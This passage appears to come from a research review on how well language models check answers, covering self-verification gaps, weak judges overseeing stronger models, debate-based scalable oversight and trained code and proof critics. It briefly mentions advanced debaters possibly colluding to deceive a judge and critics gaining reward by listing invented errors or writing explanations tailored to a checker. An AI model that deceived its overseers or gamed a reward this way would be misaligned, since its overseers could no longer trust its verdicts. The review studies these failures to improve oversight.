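The direction of the gap also depends on the task. Sieker and Zarrieß's *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* studied pragmatics and found that many models were much better at judging whether a remark suited its context than at producing one that did. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that are better at answering a set of questions also tend to be better at judging answers to them. That correlation is across models, so we can't infer from it whether any given model judges better than it answers.

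### Self-checking as a measure of confidence

A system can also use self-checking to decide when to withhold an answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, averaged over the option's length. Phalod then asked the model whether its choice was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" to measure its confidence.

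The main score was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's self-check scored 0.886, while the probability it had originally assigned to its choice scored 0.555. If the model withheld its less confident answers to keep errors to 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using the self-check but only 1% using the original probability.

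However, the original length-averaged probability was a weak baseline. Using each option's total probability instead gave a score of 0.753 with no second pass. On TruthfulQA, total probability scored 0.742 and the self-check scored 0.667. Much of the information in the self-check was therefore already available from the first pass.

Other models did worse. The smallest, TinyLlama, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA with one wording of the self-check, which means it usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.614 to 0.494. That drop is weak evidence about how well reasoning models check their work, because Phalod took the verdict from a single word, leaving the model no room to reason. The model also answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing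 among four options.

Each model gave one answer per question, so a high AUROC could come from recognising hard questions. That would not help the model choose among several attempts at the same question.

### Can a model recognise a fact it cannot recall?

Davidson and colleagues dispute the conclusion that models have no gap on factual questions. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. Throughout training, they asked the models to supply each fact and to judge proposed versions of it.

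Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed as recall caught up. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed and recognition declined more slowly, so the gap reopened.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a leading commercial model, GPT-5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. It could often neither recall nor recognise the answer for older or less widely reported events, and it could do both for well-covered ones.

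They argue that the facts in Natural Questions may be familiar enough for the models to recall them as well as they recognize them. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, since the Qwen-2 models answered between 14% and 41% of those questions correctly. The explanation could still work if the models knew some facts thoroughly and had learned almost nothing about the rest, but then very few facts could be partly learned, which is the stage where Davidson and colleagues find the gap.

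The source of the wrong answers may explain more of the disagreement. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied wrong answers themselves. A model that names London as the capital of France has already treated London as the most plausible answer, so it will probably accept London when asked to check it, but it may easily reject Madrid if someone else supplies it. If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball scores as accurately as the supplied ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and the model's own mistakes are probably harder to reject. Both findings could be correct if there is a gap when models judge supplied answers and almost none when they filter answers they recalled themselves.

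Recognition can also fail when a fact changes. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge them, so their verdicts didn't show which was current.

### What a self-gap can be used for

A positive self-gap measured on repeated answers to the same question is a good reason to filter those answers, and often to train on the filtered set. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applied this to tasks with no answer key, such as fiction writing. The models trained on comparisons between pieces of writing, and larger models benefited more. After training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's writing won 54.6% of comparisons with the original model's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's won 75.2%.

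A self-gap on easy problems may not extend to harder ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but it could not give itself useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight. A 1-billion-parameter model often changed right answers to wrong ones when revising. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with the true answers. However, other researchers have reported successful self-training in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

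How well a model checks its own answers doesn't determine how well another judge would check them. A self-gap depends on how often a model accepts its own right answers and its wrong ones, and another judge will accept each at a different rate than the model does. Two models with the same self-gap can also make very different mistakes. One may make arithmetic slips that any reader could find, while the other may rely on a false claim that only a specialist would question.

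Self-filtering can make the other judge's work harder. In the first example, the model rejects 24 of its 40 wrong answers and accepts the other 16. Suppose a second judge can detect only the 24 errors that the model rejects. It would look useful in a test on the unfiltered answers, where it would catch 60% of the mistakes, but it would catch none after the model had filtered them. In debate by self-play, the opponent is another copy of the model, so it may miss the same 16 errors unless training to win teaches it to look harder.

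## What changes when the judge is weaker than the model it judges?

Pairings of different models are easier to compare in a grid, with generators as rows and verifiers as columns, both ordered from least to most capable. Each cell contains that pairing's GV-Gap, the points of accuracy gained by filtering. The diagonal contains the self-gaps, where a model checks its own answers. Above the diagonal, a stronger model checks a weaker one. Below it, a weaker model checks a stronger one, as oversight requires.

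### Two invented grids

The numbers in the next two grids are invented. In the first, a weak judge is useful:

| Generator | Small verifies | Medium verifies | Large verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Medium | +5 | +8 | +14 |
| Large | +4 | +6 | +7 |

In the second, also invented, a weak judge is useless or worse:

| Generator | Small verifies | Medium verifies | Large verifies |
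|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Medium | 0 | +8 | +14 |
| Large | −4 | 0 | +7 |

The two grids have the same values on the diagonal, where each model checks itself, and above it, where a stronger model checks a weaker one. Measuring those cells therefore can't show which grid applies. In the first grid, the small model's verdicts raise the large model's accuracy by 4 points, more than half the gain the large model gets from checking itself. In the second, they lower it by 4 points. The large model might make arithmetic slips in the first case, which the small model can spot, and mistakes in advanced mathematics in the second, which it can't.

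### When small models check large ones

Song and colleagues filled in four grids of this kind with real models answering GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. They used three sizes of Llama-2 and four sizes of Qwen-2, and scored answers either by the probability the verifier gave to the word "Correct" or by a mark from 1 to 10 after written reasoning. The second method gave these gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2:

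| Generator | 0.5B verifies | 1.5B verifies | 7B verifies | 72B verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.64 | +2.36 | +5.06 | +21.60 |
| 1.5B | +0.10 | +2.78 | +3.79 | +15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | +1.55 | +1.97 | +5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | +0.67 | +1.04 | +2.28 |

For every generator, the gap grows as the verifier gets larger, and with one exception it shrinks as the generator gets larger. The biggest gains by far come when the largest model checks the smallest. Filtering the largest model's answers by the smallest model's scores makes them worse.

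Across the four grids, all 14 self-gaps are positive, but 5 of the 18 gaps below the diagonal are negative. One, at −0.07, is effectively zero. The other four come from the two smallest Qwen-2 models checking a model at least 14 times their size. Song and colleagues conclude that a smaller model might be a way to check a larger one using less compute, but that a positive gap isn't guaranteed.

Some weak verifiers improved a stronger model's accuracy. With the "Correct" method, the half-billion-parameter model raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.88 points, slightly more than the 4.66 points the larger model gained by checking itself. But the same small model lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.10 points, so its success with the 7-billion-parameter model would have been a poor guide to its effect on a stronger generator.

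A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes may be harder to catch. Either could shrink the gap down each column, and this measure doesn't separate them. If the verifier in the first example of one hundred answers kept the same error rates with a generator that was right 90% of the time, it would raise accuracy to only 95%, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 5 with no change in the verifier's skill. Fewer mistakes can't explain a negative gap, which requires the verifier to favour wrong answers over right ones on enough questions to outweigh the others.

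### How a check can do harm

Zhou and colleagues looked at individual verdicts and found a habit that could produce this result. Their verifiers tended to work out an answer of their own and compare it with the one they were judging. Suppose a judge does nothing else, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. For a question with one right answer, let s be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and m the chance that a wrong answer from the judge matches a given wrong answer from the generator. Then:

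`true positive rate = s`

`false positive rate = (1 − s) × m`

Suppose a judge accepts an answer only when it matches its own. If the judge is right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers match the generator's 20% of the time, it accepts 60% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, so filtering raises the share of right answers. On a harder question with a tempting wrong answer, the judge might be right only 10% of the time, and its wrong answers might match the generator's 50% of the time. It then accepts 10% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so filtering lowers the share of right answers. A weak judge will face more questions of the second kind than a strong one.

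A judge that works this way gets no benefit from checking being easier than answering, because it recognises a right answer exactly as often as it can produce one. To supervise a stronger model on problems the judge can't solve, it has to use information in the solution itself, for example by following the steps and noticing one that fails.

### Why a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch

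Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected, to find out whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch or only rarer. Each of their 15 models judged answers from all 15. Strong generators make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which could have made those mistakes look subtler than they were. The researchers therefore kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

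Verifiers still rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generators got stronger. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Verifiers continued to accept most right answers, and nearly all of those from the strongest generators, so they came closer to approving everything as the generators improved.

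The examples Zhou and colleagues examined suggest why the decline occurs. Weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, which gave the verifier a reason to reject them. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that point, so the finished solution looked orderly. Zhou and colleagues also found the decline in knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning, and when they repeated the test with reasoning models.

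Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 17% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 87% of the time, while approving every answer would be correct 90% of the time. Keeping only the answers the judge accepts would still raise accuracy by about one point.

The fall from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of capability alone. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and Llama comes from a different one, so the verifier may have been more likely to accept answers that resembled its own. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, and they came from several families.

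This pattern also explains why so much of the benefit of verification lies above the diagonal. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma-2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

### When a weak judge matches a strong one

How much a judge's weakness matters depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often their models solved each problem, and compared each verifier's balanced accuracy with its own success at answering. On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the two rose together almost linearly, with correlations above 0.9, so a weaker judge is at a clear disadvantage on these problems.

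On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for verifiers that were good at solving problems. In natural-language reasoning, it fell below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A weak judge can look more adequate than it is when the stronger judge it is compared with also does badly. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model performed similarly when checking answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the smaller model rejected more wrong answers than GPT-4o on natural-language reasoning. But both missed more than half of the errors there, and filtering never raised the strong generator's accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. A comparison between two judges therefore needs to include how much each improves on having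 no judge.

### Weaker judges and different judges

Much of the evidence on pairs of models concerns judges that differ from the generator, whether or not they are weaker. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most when the verifier came from another family, less when it was a different model from the same family, and least when they checked themselves. This doesn't show that a weaker judge would help, because each verifier's cross-family figure is an average over all the solvers from other families, some weaker than the verifier and some stronger. A good average could come entirely from strong models checking weak ones. The gains were also larger for verifiers that were better at solving the problems themselves, which agrees with the rising rows in Song and colleagues' grids.

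Family is also a rough guide to how different two models are. The DeepSeek models in the study, for instance, were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its own larger model. Lu and colleagues therefore measured similarity directly, by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and comparing the two models' lists problem by problem. Across 108 cross-family pairings of twelve models, the gain was smaller when the solutions were more alike, which is consistent with the leniency towards similar wrong answers described earlier. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result for these pairings.

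In the simple model of a judge that compares answers, a weaker judge has a lower s because it is right less often, and a judge that differs more from the generator has a lower m because it is less likely to make the same mistakes. Replacing a model's self-check with a verdict from a smaller model of another family changes both s and m, so the result could be better or worse.

The similarity result may partly reflect capability. Two accurate models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and an accurate solver makes fewer mistakes, which are also harder for a verifier to catch. To isolate the effect of similarity, an experimenter would have to use one generator and compare verifiers that solve the problems equally well but resemble it to different degrees.

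Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, came closer to separating the two. They ran the first model's answer through a second model and treated low probability under the second model as a sign of error. Their seven models ranged from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, how well this signal separated right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC) had almost no relation to how much more accurate the second model was than the first (a correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA, which asks open trivia questions, a stronger verifier did help (a correlation of 0.63).

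Gorbett and Jana conclude that, for multiple-choice knowledge questions, a verifier of the same size from a different family is enough. For open questions, they think the verifier needs knowledge that the generator lacks. But models of the same size can differ considerably in ability, and in one of their best results, an AUROC of 0.896 on MMLU, the verifier was the stronger model. It was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered 72% of the questions correctly, and it read answers from an OLMo model of the same size that answered 56% correctly.

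Every verifier in Gorbett and Jana's study was at least as accurate as the generator it checked, but they suspect that the signal gets worse as the verifier's advantage shrinks or reverses. On TriviaQA, where the Qwen model was only one point more accurate than a Mistral model, its surprise at the Mistral model's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. One pairing is thin evidence, but it's the closest the study comes to testing a weaker verifier.

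Their comparison of methods is also discouraging for weak judges, because the best method by a wide margin depends on the verifier being able to solve the problem. They tried three ways of using the verifier on GSM8K, among pairs in which it was more than five points more accurate. Having it solve the problem and checking whether the answers agreed gave an average AUROC of 0.898. Measuring its surprise gave 0.623, and asking it directly whether the answer was correct, with no room to reason, gave 0.603.

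### How a debate judge fares as the gap grows

All of these results come from verifiers that read an answer and give a verdict. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead studied games between an overseer and the model it oversees, and estimated how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between them. The games were debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

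They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

`chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen rating − overseer rating) / 400))`

Two players with equal ratings each win half their games, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen party, and compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to rise linearly with general ability, but to stay flat among models too weak to play and among models that had mastered the game.

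In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. When the question was about a passage, the judge couldn't see the passage. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. On three of the datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they were no harder to judge as debaters. On the fourth, BoolQ, a model's general rating made little difference in either role.

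The line for debaters is flat because one argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so a stronger pair brings more skill to both sides. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues studied answers read alone, with nobody arguing the other side, and found that a better generator made the verifier's job harder. Engels and colleagues did not compare their judges with the same judges working alone, so their results don't show whether hearing the debates helped.

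If the debaters' line really is flat, the judge's own ability limits oversight in this game. Engels and colleagues estimated that success would fall as the difference in general ability grew. At a difference of 400 points, they estimated a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random.

That figure already allows for help from intermediate models. Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time would both work only 52% of the time.

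The 51.7% is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted lines don't level off. The models Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no judge faced debaters rated 400 points above it. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect which answers people prefer in conversation, which is only loosely related to skill at judging arguments. The upward slope for judges is better supported, since it appeared on three datasets within the tested range. The flat slope for debaters depends on the two really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that more advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

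## Does telling good answers from bad mean being able to show the flaw?

Most of the verifiers described so far only had to accept an answer, reject it or give it a score. In a debate, rejecting the opponent's answer isn't enough, because the judge needs a reason to agree. The binary search program with the overflow bug illustrates four abilities that a test can measure separately. A model may be able to:

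- *sense* that something is wrong, by labelling the program buggy
- *locate* the error, by pointing to the line that computes the midpoint
- *state* the error so that someone else can confirm it, by explaining that the sum overflows and giving a list length that breaks the program
- *repair* the program, by computing the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2`.

A model can repair a program without locating the bug by discarding the program and writing a new one. Mahmud (2026) notes in *RTLReviewBench* that models can often pass hardware code repair tests this way.

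A debate judge needs the critic to state the error but not to fix it, since the judge only has to decide whether the answer is wrong. But researchers who train critics often count a critique as useful if it leads to a better answer.

### Comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques

The distinction between sensing a flaw and stating it comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained five OpenAI language models of increasing ability, mainly to summarise one aspect of a passage. Each model learned six related tasks:

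| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question | An answer |
| Discrimination | A question and an answer | Whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | A question and an answer | A description of a flaw |
| Judging critiques | A question, an answer and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Guided revision | A question, an answer and a critique | A new answer that addresses the critique |
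| Direct revision | A question and an answer | A better answer |

In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game, and the revised summary added that the game was Minecraft.

Each model learned all six tasks together, so if its verdicts are better than its critiques, the reason can't be that a more knowledgeable model gave the verdicts.

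To compare the abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how much each one helps in choosing among several answers to the same question:

- *G* (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- *D* (discrimination) is the average quality of the answer chosen when the model writes N answers and picks the one its own verdicts rate least likely to be flawed.
- *C* (critique) is the average quality of the answer chosen when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, and a person picks the answer with the least serious valid criticism.

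Their main results use N = 2. The three gaps are then:

`GD gap = D − G`

`GC gap = C − G`

`CD gap = D − C`

The GD gap is a self-gap, and the GC gap is its equivalent for critiques. The CD gap is how much better the model is at telling answers apart than at showing a person what is wrong with them. Every choice is between answers to the same question, so a model gets no credit for recognising hard questions.

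On summarisation, verdicts (D) and critiques (C) both led to better answers than a single attempt, but verdicts helped more. This CD gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Showing a person eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised C, though apparently not to the level of D. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may detect problems that they cannot or do not put into a critique.

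They give the example of a model that might recognise which contractor wrote a summary from the writing style, having learned that this contractor's summaries often contain flaws. Its verdicts would be right more often than chance, but it couldn't point to a flaw in the summary. Such a verdict is useful for filtering answers but not for a debate, because the judge would have nothing to confirm.

### Why critiques sometimes beat verdicts

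Saunders and colleagues also tested artificial tasks, for which a hand-written program could check every answer and critique. Verdicts again beat critiques on 3-SAT, a puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. But critiques beat verdicts on adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions.

It seems odd that a model could show a flaw more reliably than it could detect one. They suspect, but did not test, that this happens because C includes help from outside the model. The critic can try an objection it has little confidence in, and the checking program rejects it if it is false, whereas nothing corrects the model's own verdicts in this way.

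A simple case shows how this can reverse the order. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, and ties are broken at random, then choosing between two answers gives:

`accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(T − F)`

In the first example of one hundred answers, 60% were right (p), and the verifier accepted 90% of the right ones (T) and 40% of the wrong ones (F), so D is 72%. Now suppose the same model writes critiques that state a real flaw in 55% of the wrong answers, and a perfect checker dismisses all its other objections. T rises to 100% and F to 45%, so C is 73.2%. C is higher than D because the checker dismisses every objection to a right answer, which outweighs the drop in wrong answers caught from 60% to 55%.

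This help is legitimate, since debate also has a judge who can dismiss bad objections, but how much it helps depends on how accurate the judge is. The program that checked critiques of the addition problems never made a mistake, while a judge weaker than the critic will make some.

Writing a critique can also improve a model's judgment. Mahmud asked models to review hardware designs, giving the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict. Gemma 4, for example, approved a circuit and then explained that it computed the logical operation XOR when the specification asked for the opposite, XNOR. When the models gave the reason first, they got all 15 right. The verifier in the 2022 experiments also gave its verdicts immediately, with no written reasoning, so critiques could have less of an advantage there if it reasoned first.

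Critiques could also have an advantage when people don't know about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label vulnerable code as safe, so a model trained on their labels would learn to approve it. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and people could then confirm it.

On summarisation, they also had the model judge its own critiques in place of a person. The model had to choose between an honest summary and one written to mislead. It wrote several critiques of each summary, then decided using the score it gave the most helpful one. This never worked as well as the model's direct verdict, and adding more critiques seemed unlikely to close the gap. They note that the scores may have favoured small complaints over serious ones, which would understate how well the method could work.

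### Do critics keep up with the answers they criticise?

Larger models gave better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which human reviewers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Even when a person had found a flaw, a given critic was less likely to give a helpful critique of a larger model's summary. Similarly, *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators.

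Larger models gave helpful critiques of their own answers more often, because the critic's improvement outweighed the added difficulty. This is encouraging for debate, where a debater faces a copy of itself. But the trend was less consistent on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They had trained the models only to imitate people, and did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

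### Critics that find more bugs also invent more

A later OpenAI project did use reinforcement learning. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, recorded an explanation of each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

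CriticGPT found more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers rated critiques separately for finding the known bug, covering every serious problem, and including invented bugs or trivial complaints. The main difficulty was that models that invented bugs more often also found more real ones, which a single quality rating would have hidden. A longer list of objections is more likely to include both the real bug and a false claim. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but still many more than people did.

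The researchers could choose a point on this trade-off by having CriticGPT search through many critiques and adjusting how much credit longer ones received. They did not know which balance would be best for training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's later code reviewer, describes the same trade-off with GPT-5. Asking the model for every possible issue finds more real ones but also raises more false alarms, and asking only for serious bugs does the reverse.

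Tests that include only flawed answers can't measure how often a critic rejects correct ones. Mahmud gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware modules, one correct and one buggy, showing a model one module at a time. GPT-4.1 approved 2% of the buggy modules, and fewer than ten of its correct rejections relied on a false technical claim. On buggy code alone, it would look like an excellent critic. But it also rejected 59% of the correct modules, while the best models rejected only 2%. Elasky and colleagues also saw critics in their debates fabricate objections to correct answers.

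GPT-4.1 tended to reject correct code, whereas models in many earlier tests accepted too many wrong answers. The instructions may partly explain this, since they warned reviewers not to assume that valid-looking code worked. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the logic before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

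GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly rejected a hardware module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was much weaker than this average suggests, labelling 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explaining only 41% of them.

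*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts and explanations across medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had marked the errors in long written solutions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse than the other two at identifying the error. Someone choosing a critic by its verdicts alone would have missed this difference.

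Subtracting the explanation score from the verdict score doesn't give the gap, because the verdict score covers all the solutions and the explanation score covers only the flawed ones. A score of 100% is also an unrealistic target for explanations. On the science questions, the best model identified the error the expert had marked 69% of the time. Even when the researchers gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it agreed with the expert about the first error only 79% of the time. A solution can go wrong in several places, and careful readers may disagree about which error came first.

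The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time and human experts 26%, though the experts often disagreed with one another. This matters in debate because a critic may raise a bad objection to an answer that really is wrong. A judge who accepts the objection reaches the right verdict but rewards the critic for a false claim.

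Kong and colleagues' mathematical benchmark allows a direct subtraction. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models judge 888 proofs written by other models, at undergraduate and doctoral level. They scored each judgment twice, first on the verdict alone and then on whether the reasons also agreed with an expert's analysis. Some of the results were:

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with sound reasons | Valid proofs accepted (verdict alone) |
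|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed the stricter test. Across all 11 models, scores fell by an average of 12.3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 missed many more bad proofs than GPT-5.5, but when it rejected one, its reasons were nearly always sound. It also rejected far fewer valid proofs. Which model would make the better critic depends on how well the judge can dismiss a false objection.

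These figures may understate how often a critic could win a debate honestly. The stricter score penalises incomplete explanations as well as wrong ones, but a judge needs only one confirmed fatal error to reject a proof. The researchers also selected proofs on which an earlier verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so the errors are probably harder to find than in a random sample.

### Training critics to be right and useful

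Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts doesn't train it to describe the right flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained to grade proofs. The model could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the same low score as an expert, even if the errors it listed did not exist.

They therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the listed errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The checker's average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But because the same checker's ratings were used in the reward, some of the increase could come from the model learning to write explanations that the checker rates highly, even if they are no better.

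Shao and colleagues report that confirming a listed error is easier than finding one, and that models learn to confirm errors from fewer examples. This supports Leike's narrower claim about bugs, but it isn't evidence about weak judges, because Shao and colleagues then trained one model to do both tasks.

Rewarding critics only for the repair causes a different problem. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to advise another model, which then revised its answer. When the reward depended only on the revised answer, some critics became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. When the reward favoured corrections, critics became too aggressive and talked the other model out of right answers. In both cases, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

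Their solution was to train critics first on verdicts and then on verdicts and revisions together. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| Critic's training | Accuracy of its verdicts | Accuracy of revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Revisions only (an earlier method called CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Verdicts only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
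| Verdicts, then both | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Training on verdicts alone gave much more accurate verdicts than training on revisions alone, but no better revisions. Training on both gave the best results on both measures. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for critics of AI-built websites. Rewarding both abilities worked better than rewarding either alone, and the better single reward depended on the benchmark.

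The reward also affects how specific a critique is. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compared critics trained on another model's preferences between critiques with critics trained on the revisions their critiques led to. The preference-trained critics gave fuller analyses but vaguer advice, and they sometimes criticised the wrong thing. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded both verdicts and revisions, and its critics learned to locate the first faulty step in a solution without training on individual steps.

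A successful repair still doesn't prove that the critic stated a flaw. The critic could solve the problem itself and pass on the answer, or the other model could find the error on its second attempt. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries when they had a good critique, but writing several revisions without a critique and picking the best may have worked better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also notes that the critique may not be what caused an improvement, and adds that an accurate critique can be too difficult for the other model to carry out.

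### Who has to be able to check the critique?

"Actionable" therefore means different things in different experiments. The table compares what each experiment rewards or measures and what the checker can use.

| Study | Abilities that count | How the critique or repair is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues (C) | Stating | A person reads the passage, or a program checks against the known answer |
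| McAleese and colleagues | Stating | Raters see a description of the known bug |
| Recchia and colleagues | Locating or stating, depending on the dataset | A model compares it with an expert's account of the error |
| Kong and colleagues (stricter score) | Sensing, locating and stating | A model compares it with an expert's analysis |
| Mahmud (explanations) | Sensing and stating | Models see the correct module and the failed simulation, and a person reviews suspect cases |
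| Shao and colleagues | Sensing and stating | A trained model reads the proof and the listed errors |
| Xi and colleagues | Sensing and repairing | The known answer shows whether the verdict and revision are right |

In most of these experiments, the checker already knows the answer or the flaw. This makes the scores more reliable, but it doesn't show that a judge without that information could confirm the critique. A rater who has read a description of a bug will recognise it in a critique that another reader might not understand.

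*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers a definition closer to what debate needs. A critique has a claim and a *witness*, which is evidence that lets a verifier evaluate the claim, such as a failing test or a counterexample. The critique is valid if a particular verifier upholds it within a fixed limit on effort. In the binary search example, the claim is that the sum overflows and the witness is a list of 1.5 billion entries. This critique could be valid for a judge who knows the largest number Java can store and invalid for one who doesn't.

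This definition makes actionability depend on the judge as well as the critic. It also lets a critic object that an answer skips too many steps for the verifier to check. But if the judge makes mistakes, a critique can be valid in this sense and still be false, so an experimenter also needs to know whether the critique is true.

Even a critique that proves its point can include false claims. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) therefore rates a critique's strength separately from its correctness. Adding a false claim to a good critique usually makes it less correct but no weaker, because the original point still stands. But a judge who has to check every claim will spend effort on the false one.

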